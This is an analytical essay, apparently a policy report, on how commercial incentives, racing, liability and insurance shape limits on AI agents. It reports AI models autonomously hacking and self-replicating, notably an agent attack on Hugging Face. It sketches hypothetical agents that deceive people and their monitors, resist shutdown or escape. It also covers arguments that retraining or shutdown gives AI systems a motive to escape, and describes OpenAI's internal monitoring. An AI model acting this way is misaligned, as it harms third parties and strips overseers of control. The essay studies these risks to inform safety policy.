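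Refusals would have done more than secrecy to prevent these copies. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, though Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40. A vendor can strengthen refusals in a model it hosts and close the account of a customer who keeps trying. Qwen3.5-122B also refused in 77 of 124 runs, but nobody can make refusals permanent in a model whose weights other people hold.

### Why a release cannot be undone

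A developer that keeps its weights secret can publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. Barnett classifies the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily they could be reversed. Releasing a catastrophically dangerous model or an autonomous one falls in the worst category, "almost impossible". Sharing the weights with a small group is only slightly easier to reverse, because the authorities could hardly confirm that nobody had passed them on.

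Developers have a reason to test a model for longer before publishing its weights than before hosting it. If they discover a dangerous ability three months after release, they can block it the same day on a hosted model, but if the weights are public, they can only warn people.

A model's dangerous abilities are a weaker reason for never publishing it than for delaying publication. techUK, a trade association, notes in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* that open models were around four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If another developer will publish a model with the same dangerous ability within that time, withholding the first model only delays the danger. A delay can still be valuable. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders,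 who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind.

### The dispute over open models

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, but by July 2026 both were warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that such models are harder to keep safe because their developers can't revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse.

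*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work with Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

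Critics reply that vendors of closed models would gain from the rules they support. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest firms shape its rules to keep competitors out. The vendors do have a commercial interest in such rules. If a free model limits the price of a closed one, a rule that removed the free model would let that price rise, though the rule might still improve safety.

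Rules may also burden the firms that ask for them. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those tests. Anthropic was therefore asking for a rule that would cost it money, though a large company can bear such a cost more easily than a small one. If the tests cost $5 million a year, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with $10 million would spend half of its revenue.

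The two companies were not simply asking for a ban. OpenAI has an open model of its own, and its spokesperson said Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating new models but had not explained how it would treat open ones. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but the United States did not yet have detailed ones. Supporters of open models feared that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on models made without distillation.

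Researchers also want open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study them more freely than closed ones.

An attack that July gave both sides an argument. Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading open models, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its systems. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, writes that its staff first tried and failed to analyse the attack with leading models behind commercial APIs. Such an analysis means submitting large amounts of real attack material, which a vendor's filters may well mistake for an attack. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI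 models go rogue*, reports that the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's models. An open model thus helped to contain damage done by closed ones, though Hugging Face has an interest in telling the story that way because its business depends on open models.

### Whether restriction hides the users

Gomes argues that restricting open models could make AI less safe by driving people to systems that nobody can monitor. If the only approved models belong to a few American cloud services, people in countries without their own data centres may turn to unofficial copies, offshore hosts or smuggled chips.

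Gomes has better evidence that people evade restrictions than that they move to places where their activity is less visible. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips over about eight months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent said their organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned public AI tools. Many of those tools are hosted services such as chatbots, whose vendors can still see how employees use them. The OpenClaw users who considered local models after Anthropic's April price change are a closer example of a move to less visible use, though a small one.

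The argument also depends on who moves to offshore hosts. If a ban on publishing dangerous models sends a thousand students there, the authorities can no longer monitor those harmless users. Criminals were probably avoiding monitored services already, so the ban would make ordinary use less visible while doing little to reveal dangerous use. It might still delay criminals' access to the newest model by a few months.

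Gomes adds that closed models have a similar weakness. Researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents, using the company's own service for customising models. OpenAI could screen customers' requests or shut the service down, but Zhipu can't do either for copies of GLM-5.3 already on other people's machines.

Instead of bans, Gomes proposes building checks into chips to confirm what kind of work they are doing, regardless of where the model came from. These checks would not cover older hardware, including every television box already in use.

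### Whether open models make closed vendors loosen their limits

Suppose a closed agent does $1,000 worth of work for the booking firm each month and costs $600, while an open one does $800 worth and costs $500 to host and maintain. The firm gains $400 from the closed agent and $300 from the open one. The closed agent's vendor can therefore impose restrictions that cost the firm up to $100 a month in delays and lost work before the firm would do better with the open agent. If the open agent improves to $850 worth of work, that maximum falls to $50. The cost of switching raises it slightly.

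The vendor could respond by cutting its price or by loosening its limits, most likely the ones its customers notice. The booking firm never asks its agent to attack a hospital, so a ban on attacks doesn't affect it. But the firm does notice when the agent stops every ten minutes for approval or can't start more than three sub-agents. Competition should therefore weaken limits on autonomy sooner than limits on attacks.

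Events in 2026 only partly support this. Anthropic announced in May that subscribers could use outside harnesses again, but it had just obtained more computing power, and the rival trying to win its customers was OpenAI, another closed vendor. Over the same months, both companies tightened their defences against distillation even though open models had improved. Moonshot also restricted its own model despite the competition, although a customer who wants hacking skills could choose GLM-5.3 instead.

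Pressure to loosen limits on hacking comes mainly from defenders, whose work can look like an attack. A vendor can keep those customers without loosening its limits for everyone by checking who they are, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. However, checking takes time. A large security team can apply in advance, but the booking firm might not think to apply until the night it discovers a break-in. Boudier advises companies to have an open model installed and tested before a break-in happens.

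## Where a firm's gain and public safety part

A vendor deciding how tightly to restrict its agents will consider the customers it might lose and the damage it might suffer. It has no financial reason to consider damage to other people unless somebody can make it pay. Economists call such damage an externality.

Suppose a developer would lose $2 billion if a thief stole its best model's weights or the model escaped with them, and society as a whole, including the developer, would lose $50 billion. A new security measure would cost $100 million a year and cut the yearly chance of this from 3 percent to 2 percent. The developer declines because the measure would reduce its own expected loss by only $20 million a year, even though it would reduce society's by $500 million, five times the cost.

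The developer would still buy the same protection if it cost less than $20 million. In general, a developer seeking profit pays for a measure only if it costs less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the developer's own loss. The public would want the measure if it cost less than that reduction multiplied by everyone's loss, so the developer skips any measure whose cost falls between the two limits. The harm to others can also exceed what the company is worth, which is the most the company can lose.

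The gap between a firm's gain and public safety is widest for the largest dangers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, this could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent was worthwhile even without counting benefits to future generations. One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, far more than any developer could recover from its customers.

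In this example the developer merely does too little. Sometimes it can also earn more by giving its agents more freedom.

### Customers who pay for less supervision

Customers rent agents to save staff time, and each approval an agent requests uses up some of that time. Suppose the booking firm's agent works an eight-hour day and stops every ten minutes so an engineer can check its next step. At three minutes a check, the engineer spends 2.4 hours a day on checks, which costs $192 at $80 an hour. Suppose also that on one day in 500 the checks prevent a mistake that would cost the firm $10,000 and would cost its hotels and their guests a total of $100,000.

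| Effect of dropping the checks | Average per day |
|---|---|
| Engineer's time saved | $192 |
| Cost of mistakes to the booking firm | $20 |
| Cost of mistakes to hotels and guests | $200 |

The firm gains $172 a day without the checks, so the vendor can charge up to that much more per day for an agent that doesn't stop for them. Society as a whole loses $28 a day, even after counting the firm's gain.

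If the agent improves until it makes such a mistake on only one day in 5,000, dropping the checks leaves everyone together $170 a day better off, so longer unsupervised work is not always bad for the public. But the booking firm would drop the checks in both cases, because its own losses would outweigh the cost of the engineer's time only if serious mistakes happened at least about once every 52 days.

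Vendors already sell agents that can run commands without asking for approval. Coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex can ask before they run a command, but they also have a setting, nicknamed "YOLO mode", that turns this off. Palisade used it for the open-weight models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, so no person had to approve each step of the hacking and copying. The setting is also useful for ordinary work, and it becomes more valuable as agents take on longer jobs.

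### Rivals who punish caution

A less careful rival might overtake a developer that keeps the checks and accepts lower sales. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. The model assumes that firms believe being first is enormously valuable, and that they accept that unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe that would hurt all of them, whoever built it (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*).

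Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. A firm that puts more into safety lowers its own chance of winning, while its rivals share the protection. Splitting the same total resources among more firms therefore leads them to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

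The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than this, each one races even though it expects to lose by achieving AGI. To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 billion, and otherwise earns the winner $90 billion. The winner's expected loss is $5 billion. If one of five equal firms drops out and the danger stays the same, its expected loss is $50 billion. Staying in reduces that loss to $41 billion, because the firm has a one-in-five chance of winning. No firm gains by stopping alone, even though all five would do better if they all stopped.

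Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can put more into both speed and safety, but more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower pace, because its rivals then slow down too. Rules that apply to every firm relieve the pressure to race in a similar way. A developer may therefore ask for regulation out of self-interest without trying to shut out competitors, which is another possible explanation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for rules on frontier models.

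The model is about AGI rather than self-copying agents, but containing such agents takes engineers and chips that a developer could otherwise use to build its next AI system.

Other research suggests that more rivals do not always mean more danger. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Players in that model choose how active to be, while in the later one they divide a fixed budget, so the effect of an extra firm probably depends on how the model represents their choice. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. For instance, a vendor might wait to see whether a competitor's agents caused trouble when running all night before offering its own.

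*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A company's board has more time and advice than a player in an experiment, but it also has more at stake.

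Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of racing to be first from the effect of each developer ignoring the danger it creates for the others. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. With three developers racing, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power they may put into research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Removing the contest to be first would achieve over 90 percent of that reduction in risk, even if each developer still ignored the danger to the others.

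The size of this effect depends partly on which problem one removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent.

Gan's figures describe a scenario, not real companies. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that developers put half their computing power into research, as the scenario assumes. Impatience and the externality account for less than a tenth of the safety that developers forgo at that speed, so the contest has to account for the rest. The finding that the contest matters most therefore follows partly from the method. Gan's comparison between acting alone and acting together seems more reliable. If one developer adopts the slower pace,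 its rivals slow down only part of the way.

In Gan's model, if every developer published its research findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead. Developers could publish their findings and still keep their weights secret, but one that cared only about profit would keep both secret.

### Agents that work for their own developer

The race also affects how developers use agents in their own work. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work.

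Four different companies may control a rented agent's weights, harness, machine and budget. When an agent works for its own developer, that developer controls most or all of these. It can waive its own terms of use, and no outside customer gets a bill that might reveal fifty unexpected sub-agents. The developer still has to pay for chips, so it has a reason to prevent waste, but it gains from any extra agents that speed up its research. It may therefore allow its own agents more autonomy than it would sell to the booking firm, even though those agents work much closer to its weights.

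Developers' safety policies set some limits on internal use. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required it to protect the model's weights more strongly and explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. In a February 2026 note on its page of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

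The same page records that in May 2025 Anthropic made a small change to the security standard it was about to adopt, excluding attacks by all sophisticated insiders. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A model escaping with a company login would be acting as an insider, so the change narrowed the standard's coverage of the kind of attack such a model would be most likely to make, though Anthropic may have other controls on its agents.

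OpenAI had to address the risks of using its models internally after they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

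OpenAI already monitored its agents, but not in every training run that used tools. Its new system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to other automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimates that the system takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

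If a developer's internal agents used $1 billion of computing power a year, monitoring at that rate would cost $200 million. With the losses in the opening example, the developer would recover that cost only if monitoring cut the yearly risk of theft or escape by at least ten percentage points. For society as a whole, a cut of 0.4 points would justify the cost.

### How replication lost its place in the safety frameworks

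A developer can also commit to stop or add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within months. Both policies originally covered autonomous replication, but the companies later gave it less weight. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* traces the changes.

| Date | Policy | Place of replication |
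|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Could trigger stricter safeguards |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | A "checkpoint" that did not itself require them |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | A subject for research that no longer holds up a release |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Absent from the thresholds |

The 2026 rewrite changed less for replication than the last row suggests. Anthropic's March 2025 policy already limited its thresholds to weapons and AI research. It mentioned replication in brackets, as an example of other abilities that might deserve attention once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

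OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split Model Autonomy, a broad category of risk the company had been tracking, into three parts. AI self-improvement remained a tracked risk, which means it can delay a release. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "Research Categories". OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it stopped tracking replication because the accounts of how replication would lead to severe harm were not yet mature enough.

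OpenAI's definition covers a model that survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and gains resources in ways that add up to severe harm, but without using an ability OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking. It is hard to imagine an agent doing all that harm without hacking, and a hacking agent would come under the cybersecurity rules. But copying can make a hacking agent much harder to stop, so assessing each ability separately may miss the danger of combining them.

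OpenAI also set a high threshold for severe harm, requiring thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic had described catastrophes on a similar scale in 2023. The $50 billion loss in the opening example would not meet OpenAI's threshold.

Critics disagreed about the change. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail was bound to fail, especially for replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized other parts of the document but called the new research categories good. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised a stronger emphasis on replication. Both reactions make some sense, because replication gained its own entry but could no longer delay a release.

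In 2025 Anthropic based its list of priorities on commissioned research, forecasters, outside experts and conversations with other companies. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite, none specific to replication: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone.

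*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the 2024 version, reports that the earlier policy dealt with "containment", which covered both thieves taking the weights and a model taking them itself, while the later one dealt only with security. A company guided by profit might make the same change, since it would still protect its main asset, the weights, and drop the part with less commercial value.

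Other evidence fits a commercial explanation. OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, between the releases of its agents Operator and Codex, when a broad limit on autonomy could have delayed products it wanted to sell. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

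But in 2025 both companies kept their limits on AI that does AI research, which affect their most valuable internal work. If they had only wanted to remove obstacles to profit, they would have had more reason to drop those limits. Replication is hard to measure, and it is hard to show how it would cause severe harm. These difficulties probably mattered, and commercial pressure may have made them seem more decisive. It isn't possible to tell from the published documents how much each contributed.

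Some of what OpenAI had downgraded later returned in a different form in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document that Californian and European law requires. The framework covers the risk of losing control of a model, and its highest level includes models that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI describes most of these levels as exploratory. The framework counts incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, so the $50 billion loss would qualify.

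### Reasons to restrict more than direct losses justify

Some commercial pressures favour safety more than the opening example suggests. The developer in that example turned down a $100 million measure because a theft or escape would cost it only $2 billion. If a publicly known escape also drove away enough customers to raise the loss to $10 billion, the measure would pay for itself.

Large customers may want more control even if nothing has gone wrong. A bank that gives agents access to its accounts will want to see what the agents did, limit how many sub-agents they start and be able to shut them all off. Suppose ten such customers would each bring the developer an extra $9 million in profit a year if it adopted the measure. With the $20 million in avoided losses, the measure is then worth $110 million, so the developer pays for it.

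Customers mostly pay to reduce their own risks. A bank that uses an AI agent cares whether the agent moves the bank's money to the wrong place, but has less reason to pay for protecting strangers' computers. It would also struggle to judge how well a developer watches the agents in its own research clusters. Concern for reputation is also a limited incentive, because a company loses customers only if people find out that its model was responsible, and a stray copy of an agent may leave no evidence of who made it.

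Companies may also restrict themselves to avoid stricter regulation. Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", in which developers competed to be safer. Since then 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and such policies have influenced laws in California, New York and the EU. A company that acts early can help shape rules it can already meet. But an accident at one company could lead to stricter rules for all of them, so each has a reason to leave caution to the others. Companies also have less reason to restrict themselves when regulation looks unlikely, and Anthropic named the political climate as one reason for changing its commitments.

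Anthropic reports that its policy led it to develop stronger safeguards at a reasonable cost, including filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. It expects the strictest measures to be much harder for one company to adopt alone. This fits the opening example, in which companies adopt safety measures while they cost little. GovAI thinks a company should be honest about such constraints rather than leave promises in place that it won't keep.

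OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is better evidence that a company will sometimes make a large commercial sacrifice. It slowed its own research without waiting for its competitors, Anthropic and Google, to do the same. Its motives were probably mixed. The attack was already public, and OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the highest cybersecurity level in its framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It did not stop entirely, since in August it let some Astra training continue under stricter controls.

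### Testing whether a restriction holds when the unsafe act pays

For licence clauses, one could ask whether enough money would settle the vendor's objection. More broadly, one could ask whether a given restriction would remain if the company earned more than it lost by allowing the unsafe act that the restriction is supposed to prevent.

| Restriction | When the unsafe act would pay | Would the restriction remain? |
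|---|---|---|
| Limit on sub-agents in a flat plan | When the customer pays for each token | Probably not |
| Approval before each step | When customers pay more for an agent that doesn't stop | Only if the vendor refuses to sell that version |
| Credit check on a new account | When the agent pays in advance | Probably not |
| Ban on training rival models | When the rival pays more than it would take in sales | Probably not |
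| Secret weights | When publishing them would win more business | For market leaders so far; often not for challengers |
| Refusal to help attack other people's systems | When attackers pay well | Only if the company accepts lower sales, or the law requires it |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Whenever it slows research more than it cuts the company's own losses | Only if the company accepts the delay |

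A firm's gain includes future profits as well as current ones. Anthropic may have been protecting future sales when it turned away paid requests that it linked to distillation, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do if safety cost it money. OpenAI's pause is more informative, because slower training brought the company no obvious sales.

A company's conduct is a better guide to its motives than the reasons it states. The limits that Anthropic and Google put on outside agents in 2026 did not apply to anyone who paid API prices, so they offer little protection against a dangerous agent that can pay them.

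A restriction that fails the test can still prevent harm while the unsafe act remains unprofitable, but it needs rechecking whenever prices, rivals or customers change. For example, if a market leader that had kept its model weights secret fell behind, publishing them might become its best way to win back customers, and it could not undo the release.

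## Liability, insurance and regulation

A vendor may keep a restriction it would otherwise drop if the law makes unsafe conduct expensive. Liability does this by letting people sue a company for the harm it causes them. In the earlier externality example, a developer declined a $100 million security measure that would prevent $500 million in expected losses, because only $20 million of those losses would fall on the developer. If it had to compensate everyone harmed, it would count the whole $500 million and buy the measure, even if no official knew the measure existed.

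Under a negligence standard, as with car accidents, a company pays for harm it causes only if it was not careful enough. Strict liability, which covers activities such as using dynamite or keeping a tiger, makes it pay however careful it was. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers strict liability for the most advanced AI. Negligence requires only well-established precautions, and nobody has yet established how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe. A developer could therefore meet the standard and have no legal reason to look for better precautions.

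### Harm that nobody can pay for

A company can't pay more than it owns, so if the developer in the example is worth $8 billion, it can lose at most $8 billion, whether the harm comes to $50 billion or $500 billion. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is then worth at most $80 million to it, so it declines the $100 million measure again. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care if the harm grew further.

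An extreme catastrophe could also leave no working courts, or nobody alive to sue. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an agent running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from its supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If a court finds that using this agent carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, that could give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

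American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove here. They are also reluctant to award large multiples of the actual harm, and this award would be 200 times that harm. Legislatures could change both rules, but a jury would still have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. If it settled on 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million. Weil accepts that this is difficult but points out that regulators must also estimate such risks, and before an accident has provided any evidence.

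### Hanson's formula for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler calculation in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks that for each such disaster there would be many near misses, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. The owner would be strictly liable for damages of

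*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>,

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed sum and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* counts how many of these eight conditions helped cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
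- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

Hanson does not specify values for *M* and *F*. Suppose they are $1 million and 2, and the booking firm's agent breaks into a hotel chain's servers, copies itself onto them and does $10 million of damage. If it acted as an agent, deceived the firm, escaped negligent monitoring, resisted shutdown and stole computing power, five conditions apply and the firm owes $352 million. Copying itself is not one of the conditions. If the agent had rented servers for its copies and done the same damage without stealing anything, the firm would owe half as much.

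A twelve-person firm could not pay either sum. Hanson would therefore require anyone at substantial risk of liability to carry insurance, so that they could pay if they lost in court.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, wrote that he "could see [the proposal] actually helping" if countries enforced it worldwide. Otherwise, developers could move somewhere with weaker rules. The formula also only increases damages for actual harm, so the owner of an agent caught copying itself before it hurt anyone would probably pay nothing.

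Near misses may also be rare. A deceptive agent might wait until it was likely to succeed, and a developer might fix the small failures that lead to lawsuits without removing the larger danger behind them. Weil agrees that liability would work poorly in these cases but sees no strong reason to expect them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives this view some support, since OpenAI's models did visible but limited damage and OpenAI then tightened its controls, but one case can't show that smaller incidents will also precede the worst accidents.

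### What insurance can add

Insurers charge for a risk before an accident happens. Weil suggests requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor set aside enough of its own money could not release the model. Insurance would also raise the maximum a developer has at stake. If the $8 billion developer also had $4 billion of accurately priced insurance, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save it up to $120 million, enough to justify the $100 million measure.

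Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian policy group that insurance alone would not make companies bear the costs they impose on others. Companies must also be liable for those costs, because an insurer has no reason to charge a company for harm the company would never have to pay for.

Accurate premiums could also limit autonomy without banning it. In the earlier example, the booking firm gained $172 a day by letting its agent work without checks, but the agent's mistakes cost hotels and guests an average of $200 a day. If the firm were liable for those mistakes and paid $200 a day to insure against them, it would keep the checks. If the agent later made a tenth as many mistakes, the premium would fall to $20 and the firm could profitably drop them.

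Insurers would need some way to tell riskier agents from safer ones. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. These would be estimated from the model's internal activity, and each could be adjusted with a "slider". Insurers could charge more for agents with high scores in sensitive work, and regulators could set maximum scores. Boddy and Joseph say the method still needs testing. An insurer would also have to learn how the scores relate to accidents, since an agent can be very persistent about something harmless.

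Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) described cover for AI agents as a growth opportunity, but Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes insurers moving away from AI. Since January 2026, standard clauses have let American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies, so a firm that uses agents can't assume that its existing policy covers them. Some specialist insurers sell separate policies for AI errors.

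An insurance exclusion may make a firm more careful, because the firm has to bear the loss itself, but it does little to restrain a firm with nothing to lose. Tech Policy Press describes a more hopeful precedent from the 2010s, when insurers could not assess the risk of cyberattacks and grew nervous about covering them. Precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, then became standard. However, cyberattacks are common enough for insurers to learn from the claims, and insurers have few or no claims involving self-copying agents.

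### Finding out which agent did it

A victim can't sue, and an insurer can't raise a premium, without knowing whose agent caused the harm. In the story that opens *How to Count AIs*, a household gets faster internet partly because its AI agents are using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI investigates, the Qwen agents involved no longer exist, and nobody recognises the copy of Claude that approved part of the plan.

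Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. "Thin" identity means connecting an AI agent's action to a person who can be held responsible. "Thick" identity means working out which AI systems pursue the same goals, so that the law can influence them directly by taking away resources they need. Arbel and colleagues think both are necessary because an owner can't foresee or supervise everything an agent does.

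A hypothetical pair of twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates thick identity. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, a court has to punish both to deter them. Copies of an agent could resemble the twins in either case, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

The article proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", owned by people and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The agent in charge would have a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, for example letting one copy read network settings and another spend up to $100. A public registry would name the owner and let a bank or cloud host check each permission. Anything an agent did with a valid permission would legally be the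 company's act, even if the agent in charge did not intend it.

The agent in charge would therefore have a reason to be careful about whom it trusted, since a copy with different goals and broad permissions could spend the company's money or expose it to a lawsuit. Badly managed A-corps would run out of money, and the survivors would tend to be groups of agents that worked towards the same goals.

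### Why a copy would cost the agent something

Suppose the booking firm's agent runs an A-corp with $1,000 a month for computing power. A copy would have no money of its own, so the two would have to share the $1,000. The agent would gain by copying itself only if the copy used its share better than the original could have. If the agent wanted to do the work itself, rather than just see it done, it would have even less reason to share.

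The agent might instead send its weights to a secret server outside the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues compare the copied weights to DNA in a test tube, because they do nothing until someone runs them. The copy could not make an enforceable contract, so companies that sell computing power would have a reason to prefer registered customers.

This reasoning works best for copies that have to pay for their own computing. A worm on hacked television boxes pays nobody, and a host paid in advance has little need for an enforceable contract. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. They would eventually require agents that deal with the public to register, and businesses to check their credentials, possibly with joint liability for businesses that don't. That would give a cloud host a reason to turn away an unregistered copy, even one that paid.

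Owners of an A-corp would normally lose only what they had put into it, so the threat of a $10 million lawsuit would do little to deter an A-corp with $500 in the bank. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when a company has too little money for its business, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily with A-corps. Requiring a minimum amount of insurance would be a more direct remedy.

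A-corps would also give control of money to agents that might later turn against people. Arbel and his co-authors reply that such agents would seek resources anyway, and that authorities can see and confiscate what a registered company owns. This reply is less convincing for an agent that behaves well until it can move its money out of the authorities' reach.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) offers a way to think about such companies without deciding whether an AI system deserves rights. It treats legal personhood as a bundle of obligations that society can attach to an AI system to settle conflicts between people. The obligations useful to someone harmed by the booking firm's agent would be to have a registered owner and enough money to pay damages.

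### Whether treating AI as property gives it a reason to escape

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that existing law could make escape more attractive to a future AI system. The law treats the system as its developer's property, so the developer may switch it off or retrain it whenever a more useful replacement is available. Either would stop a misaligned system from pursuing its own goals. The threat of punishment would do little to deter it because it already expects to be switched off.

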